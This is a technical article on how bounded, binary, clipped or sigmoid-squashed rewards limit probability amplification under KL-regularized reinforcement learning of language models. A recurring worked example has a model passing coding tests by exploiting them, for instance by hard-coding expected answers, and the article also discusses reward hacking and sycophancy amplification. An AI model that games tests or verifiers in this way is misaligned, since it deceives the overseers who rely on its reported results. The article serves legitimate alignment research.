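# Bounded, binary and normalized rewards as limits on probability amplification in softmax policies

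## How reward gaps become probability ratios

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. For a language model, the score, or reward, may come from a second model that rates answers or from a program that tests the code the model wrote. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its version before this stage of training. With that penalty, the optimal model's odds between any two outputs are exactly the earlier version's odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward gap divided by a constant. Because exponentials grow fast, one badly overrated output can end up with nearly all the probability. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 appears to prevent this, since no gap can then exceed 1, but whether it does, and at what level it limits the odds, depends on the training setup.

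### Softmax policies

A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, or over actions if the system acts in steps. A softmax policy gives each output y a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

probability of y = exp(value of y / β) / (the sum of the same exponential over all outputs)

The constant β is the temperature. When β is high, the outputs are almost equally likely. As β falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the output with the highest value, and the policy approaches one that always picks that output (an "argmax" policy). Silviu Pitis calls the softmax form the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Pitis uses β for the inverse of the temperature, which multiplies the value, so a large β in that notation has the same effect as a small β here.

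### The penalized objective and its optimum

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, describes the training step as maximizing reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Write π₀ for the reference policy, the model before this stage of training, and q for any candidate policy. For a fixed prompt, the objective is

J(q) = (average reward under q) − β · KL(q ‖ π₀)

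The KL divergence is the average of log[q(y)/π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from q. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence and is also the softmax temperature.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the optimum in a few lines of calculus, and that 2026 paper's steps are easy to follow. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero:

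r(y) − β · (log[q(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log q(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same number for every output. Exponentiate, and choose c so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the optimal policy π:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy.

A zero derivative identifies only a candidate for the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, completes the proof by substituting π back into the objective, which gives J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π). The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when q = π, so π is the unique best policy. Any other policy q falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π.

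In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Now divide the optimal probability of one output, a, by that of another, b. Z cancels:

π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The last factor is the odds multiplier. It depends only on the reward gap, so adding 10 points to every reward does not change it. Amplification is an output's probability after training divided by its probability before, which equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward, so amplification never exceeds the odds multiplier between y and the lowest-reward output. A cap on the odds multiplier therefore also caps amplification.

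Some methods use an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy. This is equivalent to using a uniform reference. If π₀ spreads its probability evenly over k outputs, KL(q ‖ π₀) equals log k minus the entropy of q, and the constant log k does not affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves average reward plus β times entropy, and the optimum is the plain softmax policy with rewards as values. The odds between two outputs then equal the multiplier, because their starting odds were 1 to 1.

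### How fast the multiplier grows

Take a coding task on which the reference model passes the tests honestly 0.9% of the time, passes by exploiting the tests 0.1% of the time (say, by hard-coding the expected answers), and fails the remaining 99%. Honest passes outnumber exploits 9 to 1, and failures outnumber exploits 990 to 1. Suppose a flawed scoring model rates exploits above everything else by a fixed gap, and gives all other outputs equal scores. At β = 1 the optimum looks like this:

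| Reward gap | Odds multiplier | Probability of an exploit after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 12.9% |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.9998% |

With the temperature β fixed at 1, increasing the reward gap from 1 to 20 turns the exploit from a rare behavior into almost the only thing the model does. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so a gap of 1 at β = 0.05 has the same effect as a gap of 20 at β = 1.

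### The worry about growing gaps, and the reply

A softmax policy spreads its probability across outputs only while the reward gaps between them are small relative to β. Within that range, it seems less likely than an argmax policy to pick the output where the proxy (the measured stand-in for what the developers want) is most wrong. If some outputs have very large proxy errors, the softmax policy concentrates on them much as the argmax policy would, so it may not be a reliable safeguard against them.

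In a 2022 discussion under the Alignment Forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck described the trained policy as the original distribution times a "Boltzmann factor", the exponential above. Buck saw no general reason for this policy to exploit a flawed overseer more than best-of-N selection does, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. LawrenceC agreed only where the proxy has no huge upward errors that remain after clipping. In LawrenceC's example, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. If only sentences that score above 99 are kept, the adversarial one turns up about once in 10,000 draws. With a KL penalty instead, it is very hard to find a β that works.

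The arithmetic supports LawrenceC's claim. If the reference model gives all these sentences equal probability, β must be about 7,200 to limit the adversarial sentence to half of the output. At that β, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the model has learned almost nothing. Clipping the reward at 100 makes the adversarial sentence only as likely as the best ordinary ones.

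Less extreme cases show the same sensitivity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares two groups of answers. One group always earns a reward of 1, while the other usually earns 0 but occasionally earns a large reward R. If R is 10 and occurs 1% of the time, the second group averages 0.1. At β = 10, training favours the first group, which has the higher average. At β = 1, the rare rewards of 10 dominate the exponential average, and the second group gains about 80 times as much weight as the first.

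The frequency of extreme errors under the reference model therefore matters a great deal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the proxy as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies score arbitrarily high on the penalized objective with almost no gain in true utility. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, the optimal policy improves on the reference. A bounded error is always light-tailed, but its independence is a separate assumption, which is doubtful for a test exploit. Dymetman also notes in the paper on exponential families that the optimum requires the average of exp(r/β) to be finite, which holds for any reward bounded above.

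Much current training uses rewards far smaller than 100,000. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) writes this setup as a 0/1 reward with a KL penalty and obtains the same optimum as above. No reward gap can exceed 1, so no odds multiplier can exceed exp(1/β). Other setups clip the score, and the widely used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of outputs per prompt and standardizes each reward against the group. These limits answer the worry as far as the formula goes, but they do not cover a learned reward model that can return any real number, unless someone clips its output.

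A bounded reward can still have a large effect. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) report a language model whose verifier reward rose while its correctness fell, although the reward was always 0 or 1. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied much smaller reward differences. Their evaluator scored a student model's answers and shifted each score up or down by 5% of the score range, according to an incidental feature such as quote style. Across eight combinations of student and test set, the students moved towards the favoured feature by 6.0 to 64.9 percentage points compared with the same training without the shift. At the optimum of the penalized objective, a shift of at most 5% either way can multiply the odds between two answers by no more than exp(0.1R/β), where R is the width of the score range. These results cannot be used to test that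 bound, because Li and colleagues trained with GRPO, and they warn that its standardization breaks the correspondence between β and the raw reward. This is a reason for care in arguing that an effect must be small because the reward is bounded.

### Two things called a softmax policy

The formula describes a softmax over values, where the reward gap determines the odds by definition. A language model is also a softmax policy, but it applies the softmax to logits, the raw scores its last layer computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The architecture doesn't tie the gap between two logits to a gap between rewards. Gradient steps change the logits, and their final values depend on the number of steps, the step size and how the network's parameters link its outputs.

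In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati study a softmax over average observed rewards as a stylized account of why GRPO-type training works. The KL-penalized objective partly justifies this, because its optimum is a softmax over rewards weighted by the reference policy. But the odds multiplier applies exactly to a network only if it has reached that optimum.

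*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides a test of whether a policy has reached the optimum. At the optimum, the quantity r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the same for every response to a prompt. If it varies between sampled responses, the policy is not at the optimum, and the formula describes only the policy that would maximize the objective.

Some networks cannot represent the exponentially reweighted distribution at all. In the same 2022 discussion, Sam Marks described a toy model that divides a fixed budget of influence among three modules: one produces answers that are both true and persuasive, one produces answers that are only true, and one produces answers that are only persuasive. If the reward measures persuasiveness and the third module is best at it, training shifts the whole budget to that module and truthfulness is lost. Reweighting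 the original outputs by an exponential would have kept some of the link between truth and persuasiveness, but no setting of the three weights can represent the resulting distribution. Marks doubted that the example explains much of what happens in real training, but it does show that a policy can deviate from the formula without any large reward gap.

Shared parameters have a similar effect. Moya and colleagues study a policy trained by gradient ascent on a 0/1 verifier reward, with no KL penalty. They split responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected errors, as in the coding task. Correct responses and accepted errors both earn 1, so their reward gap is zero and, under the formula, the odds between them would not change. In the gradient model, the odds shift towards accepted errors whenever the parameter change that raises reward increases their log-probability more than that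 of correct responses.

The reward applies to a whole response, but the output layer assigns probabilities one token at a time. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, calculate the resulting discrepancy for the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, one leads to a single possible continuation, and the other leads to ten equally likely ones. At β = 1, reweighting whole responses favours the first token 10 to 1, while sharpening the token probabilities directly leaves the two tokens equally likely.

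### What to ask of a training setup

To judge whether a setup has a cap, and how large it is, one can work through these questions in order:

1. How far apart can the rewards of two outputs be, after any clipping or squashing? Divided by β, that gap sets the cap at the optimum.
2. Which outputs tie? A test suite gives honest passes and exploits the same reward, and the formula then preserves their 9-to-1 odds, which gradient training may not.
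3. Does the algorithm rescale the rewards before using them? Dividing by their standard deviation can turn a small raw gap into a large one.
4. Does the penalty always refer to the same fixed model, and is there a penalty at all? A limit on one round of training need not limit the total over many rounds.
5. Does the reward arrive once, or does it accumulate over a long task? Sums of small rewards can differ by a lot.
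6. Does training use true rewards or a learned estimate of future reward? An estimate can stray outside the range that the true reward respects.

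## Finding the cap for a clipped, squashed or binary reward

A setup's cap is exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the highest total reward any output could earn minus the lowest, with every bonus, penalty and transformation included. At the optimum of the penalized objective, no odds multiplier can exceed this cap.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives the same limit for rewards between −B and B. That range is 2B wide, so every output's amplification lies between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β). The optimal policy keeps every output that the reference policy can produce, because the lower limit is above zero, and it adds no new ones.

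A reward between 0 and 1 has Δ = 1, which gives these caps:

| β | Cap, exp(1/β) | Rarest behavior that could reach half of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 1 in 72 billion |
| 0.001 | about 10^434 | 1 in 10^434 |

The last column is often the easiest to interpret. If a behavior starts with probability ε, its starting odds are ε/(1 − ε). If it also outscores everything else by the full width of the range, Δ, it makes up half of all outputs when exp(Δ/β) equals (1 − ε)/ε.

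The same threshold appears in a toy model of reward hacking in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, by Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026). The reference model produces bad outputs with probability ε, and an automated judge scores them above good outputs by a margin γ. Bad outputs reach half of the total once β falls to γ/log[(1 − ε)/ε], where β is the inverse of the paper's β. In the coding task, exploits start at 0.1%. If a flawed scorer gave exploits 1 and everything else 0, they would reach half at β = 0.145. The formula for near-certainty in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) puts the exploits at 99% once β falls to 0.087.

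Testing the judge on ordinary samples may not reveal the danger. In the toy model, the true reward of a bad output is −1, so the judge's average error on samples from the reference model is ε(1 + γ), which is only 0.002 when ε = 0.001 and γ = 1.

The cap depends on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so a bound on the reward does not determine the cap without β. A rating from 0 to 10 with β = 1 has the same cap as a score from 0 to 1 with β = 0.1. The formula applies when the penalty is on the log ratio for the whole response, which is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. If the code instead averages the log ratios over the response's T tokens, β/T replaces β in the formula.

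### Terms that widen the range

Reading Δ from the code that computes the reward is safer than estimating it from a histogram of sampled rewards. Exploits make up 0.1% of outputs in the coding task, so a batch of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing none.

Many rewards that people call binary include other terms. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, but −1 for a wrong answer whose format resembles known reward hacks, so this component already has a range of 2. The method adds two weighted penalties, one for revealing the answer prematurely and one for breaking the required structure. If each penalty can subtract one more point, Δ is 4, and the cap at β = 0.1 rises from exp(10) for a 0/1 reward to exp(40), or about 2 × 10^17.

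Most of the width added by the penalties serves their purpose of suppressing hacks, but an honest solution can trigger them too. With these illustrative weights, a correct answer that incurs both penalties scores −1, while an exploit that passes the check and keeps to the format scores 1. The exploit's probability relative to the honest answer then grows by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million.

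If a reward has a maximum but no minimum, Δ is infinite and nothing limits the odds multiplier between the best output and the worst. Amplification can still have a limit, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). Z is therefore at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy, and no output's amplification can exceed exp((r_max − r̄)/β). Extremely low rewards hardly change this limit unless they are frequent or low enough to reduce the average much.

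The reward in *LongR* (2026), a method for training models to reason over long documents, is a ratio that cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Clipping it at −1 limited its range to 2 and modestly raised an 8-billion-parameter model's overall score on a long-document benchmark, from 36.23% to 36.98%. Scores rose on all five subsets, by 0.56 to 1.04 points.

### Binary rewards and pass rates

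With a binary reward, the cap translates directly into a pass rate. Let p be the reference model's pass rate on a prompt. The optimum multiplies the weight of every passing output by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of every failing output at 1, so the weights sum to

Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β)

The new pass rate p′ is p · exp(1/β)/Z, and the new failure rate is (1 − p)/Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

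p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] · exp(1/β)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so taking logs gives

logit(p′) = logit(p) + 1/β

Training adds 1/β to the logit of the pass rate, whatever the starting point.

The KL cost follows from the same weights. For every passing output, the ratio of new to old probability is p′/p. For every failing output it is (1 − p′)/(1 − p). Averaging the logarithms of these ratios under the new policy gives

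KL = p′ · log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · log[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

As β falls towards zero, p′ approaches 1 and the KL divergence approaches −log p. Dymetman describes this value as a ceiling that the optimal policies approach but never reach. For a pass rate of 1%, the ceiling is 4.61 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural).

For the coding task, where 1% of outputs pass at the start, the optimum is:

| β | Pass rate | Honest passes | Exploits | KL cost (nats) |
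|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.27% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 99.55% | 89.6% | 9.96% | 4.56 |
| 0.04 | over 99.9999% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 4.61 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 takes a 0/1 reward from barely affecting the model to nearly eliminating failures. Lowering β further to 0.04 raises the cap by a factor of more than three million but changes almost nothing, because there are hardly any failures left.

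The second limit on a binary reward is that amplification cannot exceed 1/p, because a passing output's amplification is p′/p and p′ cannot exceed 1. In the coding task, no passing output can become more than 100 times as likely, at any β. The odds multiplier can be far larger because it also includes how much less likely failing outputs become. At β = 0.1, passing outputs become 99.6 times as likely and failing outputs 221 times less likely. The product of these two factors is the odds multiplier, 22,026.

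The second limit is looser on harder prompts. When the model already passes half the time, an exploit's probability can at most double. When it passes once in 10,000 attempts, the limit is 10,000, and β = 0.1 produces an amplification of about 6,900. If the coding task were impossible to solve honestly, so that the only passes were exploits making up 0.1% of outputs, β = 0.1 would raise their share to 95.7%.

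The KL ceiling also provides a check on real training runs. If the measured divergence on a prompt is clearly above −log p, the policy is not at the optimum for any β. It has moved further than passing requires, for instance by shifting probability among outputs that earn the same reward.

Dymetman argues that β is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the starting pass rate, p, and suggests choosing a target pass rate and solving for β. For a target of 90%, Dymetman calculates β = 0.23 from a starting rate of 10% and β = 0.45 from 50%. If the starting rate is already 90%, no change is necessary and β is infinite. The coding task, which starts at 1%, needs β = 0.147. To solve for β, developers need an estimate of p, which they can get by running the check on a batch of outputs from the reference model.

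Using a single β for many prompts therefore produces very different pass rates. A β that raises a prompt's pass rate from 10% to 90% multiplies its odds of passing by 81. The same β raises a 1% pass rate to 45% and a 50% pass rate to 98.8%.

### Clipping compared with squashing

Now suppose a learned scorer replaces the test suite in the coding task. It gives failures 0, honest passes 1 and exploits 3. At β = 0.1, exploits gain a factor of exp(20) over honest work and take over completely. Clipping every score at 1 removes that advantage. Squashing the scores with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns them into 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95. The optimum under each treatment is:

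| Treatment | β | Failures | Honest passes | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores 0, 1, 3 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.000002% | 99.999998% |
| Clipped at 1 | 0.1 | 0.45% | 89.6% | 9.96% |
| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 84.4% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Sigmoid | 0.023 | 0.0003% | 0.06% | 99.94% |

Clipping gives all scores above the threshold the same value. Honest passes and exploits keep their 9-to-1 odds, but both still become about a hundred times as likely. Clipping at 2 instead would leave exploits scoring 1 point higher than honest work, which would multiply their odds against honest work by 22,026. Clipping at 0.5 would be safe against exploits, but it would erase any difference in score between good honest solutions and mediocre ones.

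The sigmoid keeps the order of the scores and compresses the differences at the top. The exploit's lead over honest work shrinks from 2 to 0.22, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of an exploit relative to honest work by 9 instead of 485 million. But honest work's lead over failure also shrinks, from 1 to 0.23, and the model still fails 84% of the time. Lowering β until honest work regains its old advantage over failure raises the exploit rate to 99.94% (last row of the table). The exploit's lead over honest work was twice honest work's lead over failure. The sigmoid makes the two leads roughly equal, and changing β can't alter their ratio.

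A sigmoid can also enlarge small gaps. The function σ(kx) is steepest at zero, where its slope is k/4, so it stretches small differences near zero whenever k is above 4. With k = 20, scores of −0.1 and 0.1 become 0.12 and 0.88. Their gap grows from 0.2 to 0.76, and at β = 0.1 the odds multiplier between them rises from 7 to about 2,000. The cap does not change, because the range is still 0 to 1. As k increases, the sigmoid approaches a step, which is the same as thresholding the score. A step puts a gap of 1 between any two scores on opposite sides of the threshold, however close they are, and removes all differences between scores on the same side. The hyperbolic tangent, another common squashing function, runs from −1 to 1, so its cap is exp(2/β).

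Developers sometimes want the steep middle of a sigmoid. *Think Right* (2025) gives a bonus to correct responses that are shorter than the median, and passes the length difference through a sigmoid that gets steeper as a setting c gets smaller. With a plain linear bonus, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 25.3% on competition mathematics problems (AIME) and 64.1% on an easier set (AMC). With a flat sigmoid (c = 0.5) it scored 31.9% and 71.3%, and with a steeper one (c = 0.1) it did better still. The paper argues that the flat curve does worse because it gives responses of quite different lengths almost the same bonus. These results concern response length, so we can't infer from them how a steep sigmoid affects reward hacking.

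### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

A KL penalty is large for large changes in probability, but much smaller for a tiny increase in the probability of something rare. If the reward for the rare thing is large enough, the tiny increase adds more to the expected reward than to the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this.

Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a proxy reward above t to 10/t, scaling everything else down to make room. Those outputs now contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly (10/t) · log[(10/t)/F(t)], where F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. Compare a heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³, with a light one, F(t) = exp(−t):

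| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, an extra 10 points of reward requires about 10 nats of KL divergence at any threshold, but with the heavy tail the required divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time, so its true usefulness is almost unchanged, yet its average proxy reward is at least 10 points higher. No fixed β prevents this, because β multiplies a divergence that can be made arbitrarily small.

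A bounded reward rules out the construction because t cannot exceed the maximum. Pinsker's inequality implies that, for a reward with range Δ, a KL divergence of d can raise the average by at most Δ · √(d/2). With Δ = 1 and d = 0.0003, the gain is at most about 0.012.

The bound has to apply to each output's reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out that squashing the policy's average reward does not help. The policies in the table above would still reach the top of the squashed scale with almost no KL divergence, and the best remaining way to improve the objective would be to reduce that divergence further, which returns the model to its original behavior.

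The size of the bound relative to β also matters. A language model with a limited context window can produce only finitely many outputs, so any reward on them has a largest value. If that value is very large relative to β, the reward behaves in practice like a heavy-tailed one.

It is still unknown how often real reward models have such tails. The same paper examined two open reward models, and most of the samples looked light-tailed. An adversarial search against one of them found an input scoring 2.24, while ordinary outputs averaged 0.33. Producing that input 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But the search covered a very small part of the possible inputs, and future reward models may differ.

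Clipping discards useful information when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty instead, replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The optimal policy then reweights outputs by a power of the reward rather than an exponential. For a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones, this limits how far the proxy reward can rise at a given divergence.

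### Experiments with bounded rewards

The most detailed test of squashing is in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, against a learned reward model using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. Their method scores a response by σ(r − r_ref), where r is its raw reward and r_ref is the raw reward of a response from the reference model. This score is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference one.

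Each model trained for one pass through about 33,000 examples. Another language model then compared its answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no change.

| Treatment of the reward | Range | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no fixed limit | 0.10% |
| Clip to one standard deviation either side of the running average | two standard deviations, moving | 0.00% |
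| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 66.98% |
| Centered sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 70.81% |

With the raw reward, training ruined the model. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it produced a jumble of technical words.

At β = 0.005, a reward between 0 and 1 has a cap of exp(200), or about 7 × 10^86. This is too large to matter in practice, so the cap does not explain the sigmoid's success. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the sigmoid's effect on the critic, the learned estimate of future reward that PPO relies on. Very large rewards make this estimate harder to learn, and its errors then cause overly aggressive updates. Another likely factor is that a short training run with a small learning rate stops well before the optimum.

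The failure of clipping fits this explanation because the clipping window was centered on the running average, so the ceiling could rise as the policy found higher-scoring responses. Min–max rescaling is a linear change, equivalent at any moment to multiplying β by the width of the observed range. If raw rewards spanned 20 points, rescaling would act like raising β from 0.005 to 0.1. Other runs by the same team are also consistent with this explanation. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and so did setting a lower fixed ceiling on the reward.

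The shape of the curve mattered even when the range did not change. Fu and colleagues also tried a steep sigmoid shifted to the right, so that rewards began on its flat lower part. It has the same range and therefore the same cap, but the policy learned slowly at first and began to exploit the reward model later in training. In their calibration data, the reward model's preference estimates tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that, which suggests that the sigmoid should flatten around this point. Above 0.8, the standard sigmoid can add at most another 0.2 of reward, however high the raw score.

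The sigmoid's benefit varied with the model and the algorithm. With PPO on a second dataset, the larger Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero when it was trained on raw rewards, while training with the sigmoid stayed stable. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. Llama-3.1-8B fell from a win rate of about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better without the sigmoid. All of these tests used dialogue data.

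A binary reward still needs a KL penalty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a binary reward to reduce hallucinations, with a verifier that uses retrieved documents to score a whole response as factually correct or not, and reports that low KL coefficients enabled reward hacking. The paper also favors this score over a 0-to-10 rating from the same verifier. Such comparisons need care because, without rescaling, the rating's range is ten times as wide, so the same β gives a cap of exp(10/β) instead of exp(1/β).

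In some setups the clipping bounds make little difference. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a learned reward for each reasoning step, and varied the clipping interval from (0, 2) to no clipping. The share of problems solved on the first attempt stayed between 52% and 58%, with no trend as the interval widened, and the unclipped run tied for the best result. Training also included a KL penalty and frequent updates to the reward model, which may have kept extreme rewards from harming training.

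## What a binary reward leaves open among outputs that pass

A pass/fail check gives honest solutions and successful exploits the same reward, so at every β the optimum of the penalized objective keeps the odds between them that the reference policy had. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

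### The reference model conditioned on passing

As β falls towards zero, failures disappear from the optimal policy and the passing outputs share all the probability in their original proportions. The limit is the reference policy conditioned on passing. With p the reference pass rate, it gives each passing output y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y)/p

and every failing output zero. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and shows that, of all the policies that always pass, it is the closest to the reference. The proof takes one line. If q always passes, then π₀(y) = p · π*(y) wherever q puts probability, so KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π*) + log(1/p), which is smallest when q = π*.

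In the coding task, exploits therefore stay at one tenth of all passes, even as their probability grows almost a hundredfold. The cap limits how much an exploit's probability can grow relative to that of honest solutions, but both can still rise as failures become less likely.

The share of exploits among passes therefore matters more than their raw frequency. Here are three tasks on which the reference model exploits the tests equally often, with β = 0.1:

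| Honest passes before | Exploits before | Exploits among passes, before and after | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 9.96% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% | 87% |

An average over tasks can hide the case in the last row, so developers need to measure the share of passes that are exploits for each task. When 1% of outputs pass, 10,000 samples yield about 100 passes, including about 10 exploits, and someone has to read the passes to find the exploits.

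### How easily a small bonus breaks a tie

The ratio stays the same only if the rewards are exactly equal. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. They also state that two outputs end up equally likely when the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the log of the starting odds. In the coding task that is β · log 9, or about 2.2β. At β = 0.1 exploits would need a bonus of 0.22 to become as likely as honest passes, but at β = 0.001 a bonus of 0.0022 is enough. A small reward for short code could provide that bonus, since hard-coded answers are often shorter than real solutions.

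GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with 100 possible outputs, including two good answers, a likelier one with reward 0.75 and a rarer one with reward 1. Under the condition, the preference should flip at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10. When they gave two answers equal rewards, the trained policy kept the reference policy's odds of 15 to 1 between them.

### What happens without a penalty

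These results depend on the KL penalty. If its coefficient β is zero, the objective is just the pass rate, and every policy that always passes scores 1. A model that always solves the task honestly, a model that always exploits the tests and any mixture of the two get the same score. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over this set of policies, which includes policies that always give the same answer.

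A flat objective leaves the outcome to the training process, and gradient ascent is not neutral between tied outputs. Suppose each output has its own logit. The gradient of the pass rate with respect to the logit of y is π(y) · (r(y) − pass rate). For two passing outputs a and b, the log odds then change at the rate

(1 − pass rate) · (π(a) − π(b))

The more likely output pulls further ahead, although both earn the same reward. The difference exp(−logit of a) − exp(−logit of b) stays constant along the way, so we can calculate where the coding task ends up. Count all failures as one output and stop when the pass rate reaches 99%:

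| Training | Honest passes | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized optimum with a 99% pass rate | 89.1% | 9.9% |
| No penalty, all honest passes are the same program | 98.9% | 0.13% |
| No penalty, honest passes are 90 equally likely programs | 67.5% | 31.5% |

In the last row, honest programs are nine times as common in total as the exploit at the start. But each honest program starts at only 0.01%, while the exploit, a single program, starts at 0.1%. By the time the pass rate reaches 99.9%, the exploit makes up half of all outputs, and its share keeps rising towards 100%. These percentages show that unpenalized training can shift probability a long way between outputs that earn the same reward, in either direction. They are not forecasts for a real network, which shares parameters between outputs.

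Training with a penalty can also end far from the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. They varied β and the random seed, and in all but one of the standard runs the model ended up producing only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which the model already preferred before this training.

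GX-Chen and colleagues describe this collapse onto a few answers, known as mode collapse, as the natural result of optimizing the objective correctly. Their theorem explains why 2 does not become as likely as 1. It does not explain the runs that settled on 2, because the optimal policy would have kept the base model's preference for 1. That policy could produce almost nothing but 1s only if the base model hardly ever wrote 2, and then no run should have settled on 2. Something in the training process must have changed the odds between the two answers, since the reward and the penalty together would have preserved them.

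### Models that cannot represent the optimum

One possible cause is that the network cannot represent the filtered model. Training must then produce another policy, and a small β makes the pass rate count for much more than closeness to the reference. The penalized objective ranks two policies by the difference in their pass rates minus β times the difference in their KL divergences from the reference. Dymetman compares a policy that passes 93% of the time and nearly preserves the reference proportions with one that passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. Their divergences are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The narrow policy ranks higher once β falls below about 0.064, although the filtered model would rank above both if the network could represent it.

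Dymetman tests this on a model small enough for exact calculation. Its outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which makes 27 sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of them, and the reference model passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. When it picks the third token it has no access to the first, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. Gradient ascent on the penalized objective, with exact gradients and no sampling noise, gave these results:

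| 1/β | Where the trained policy puts its probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over about 18 other sequences |
| 5 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 10 | 97% on 000 |
| 100 | 99.6% on 000 |

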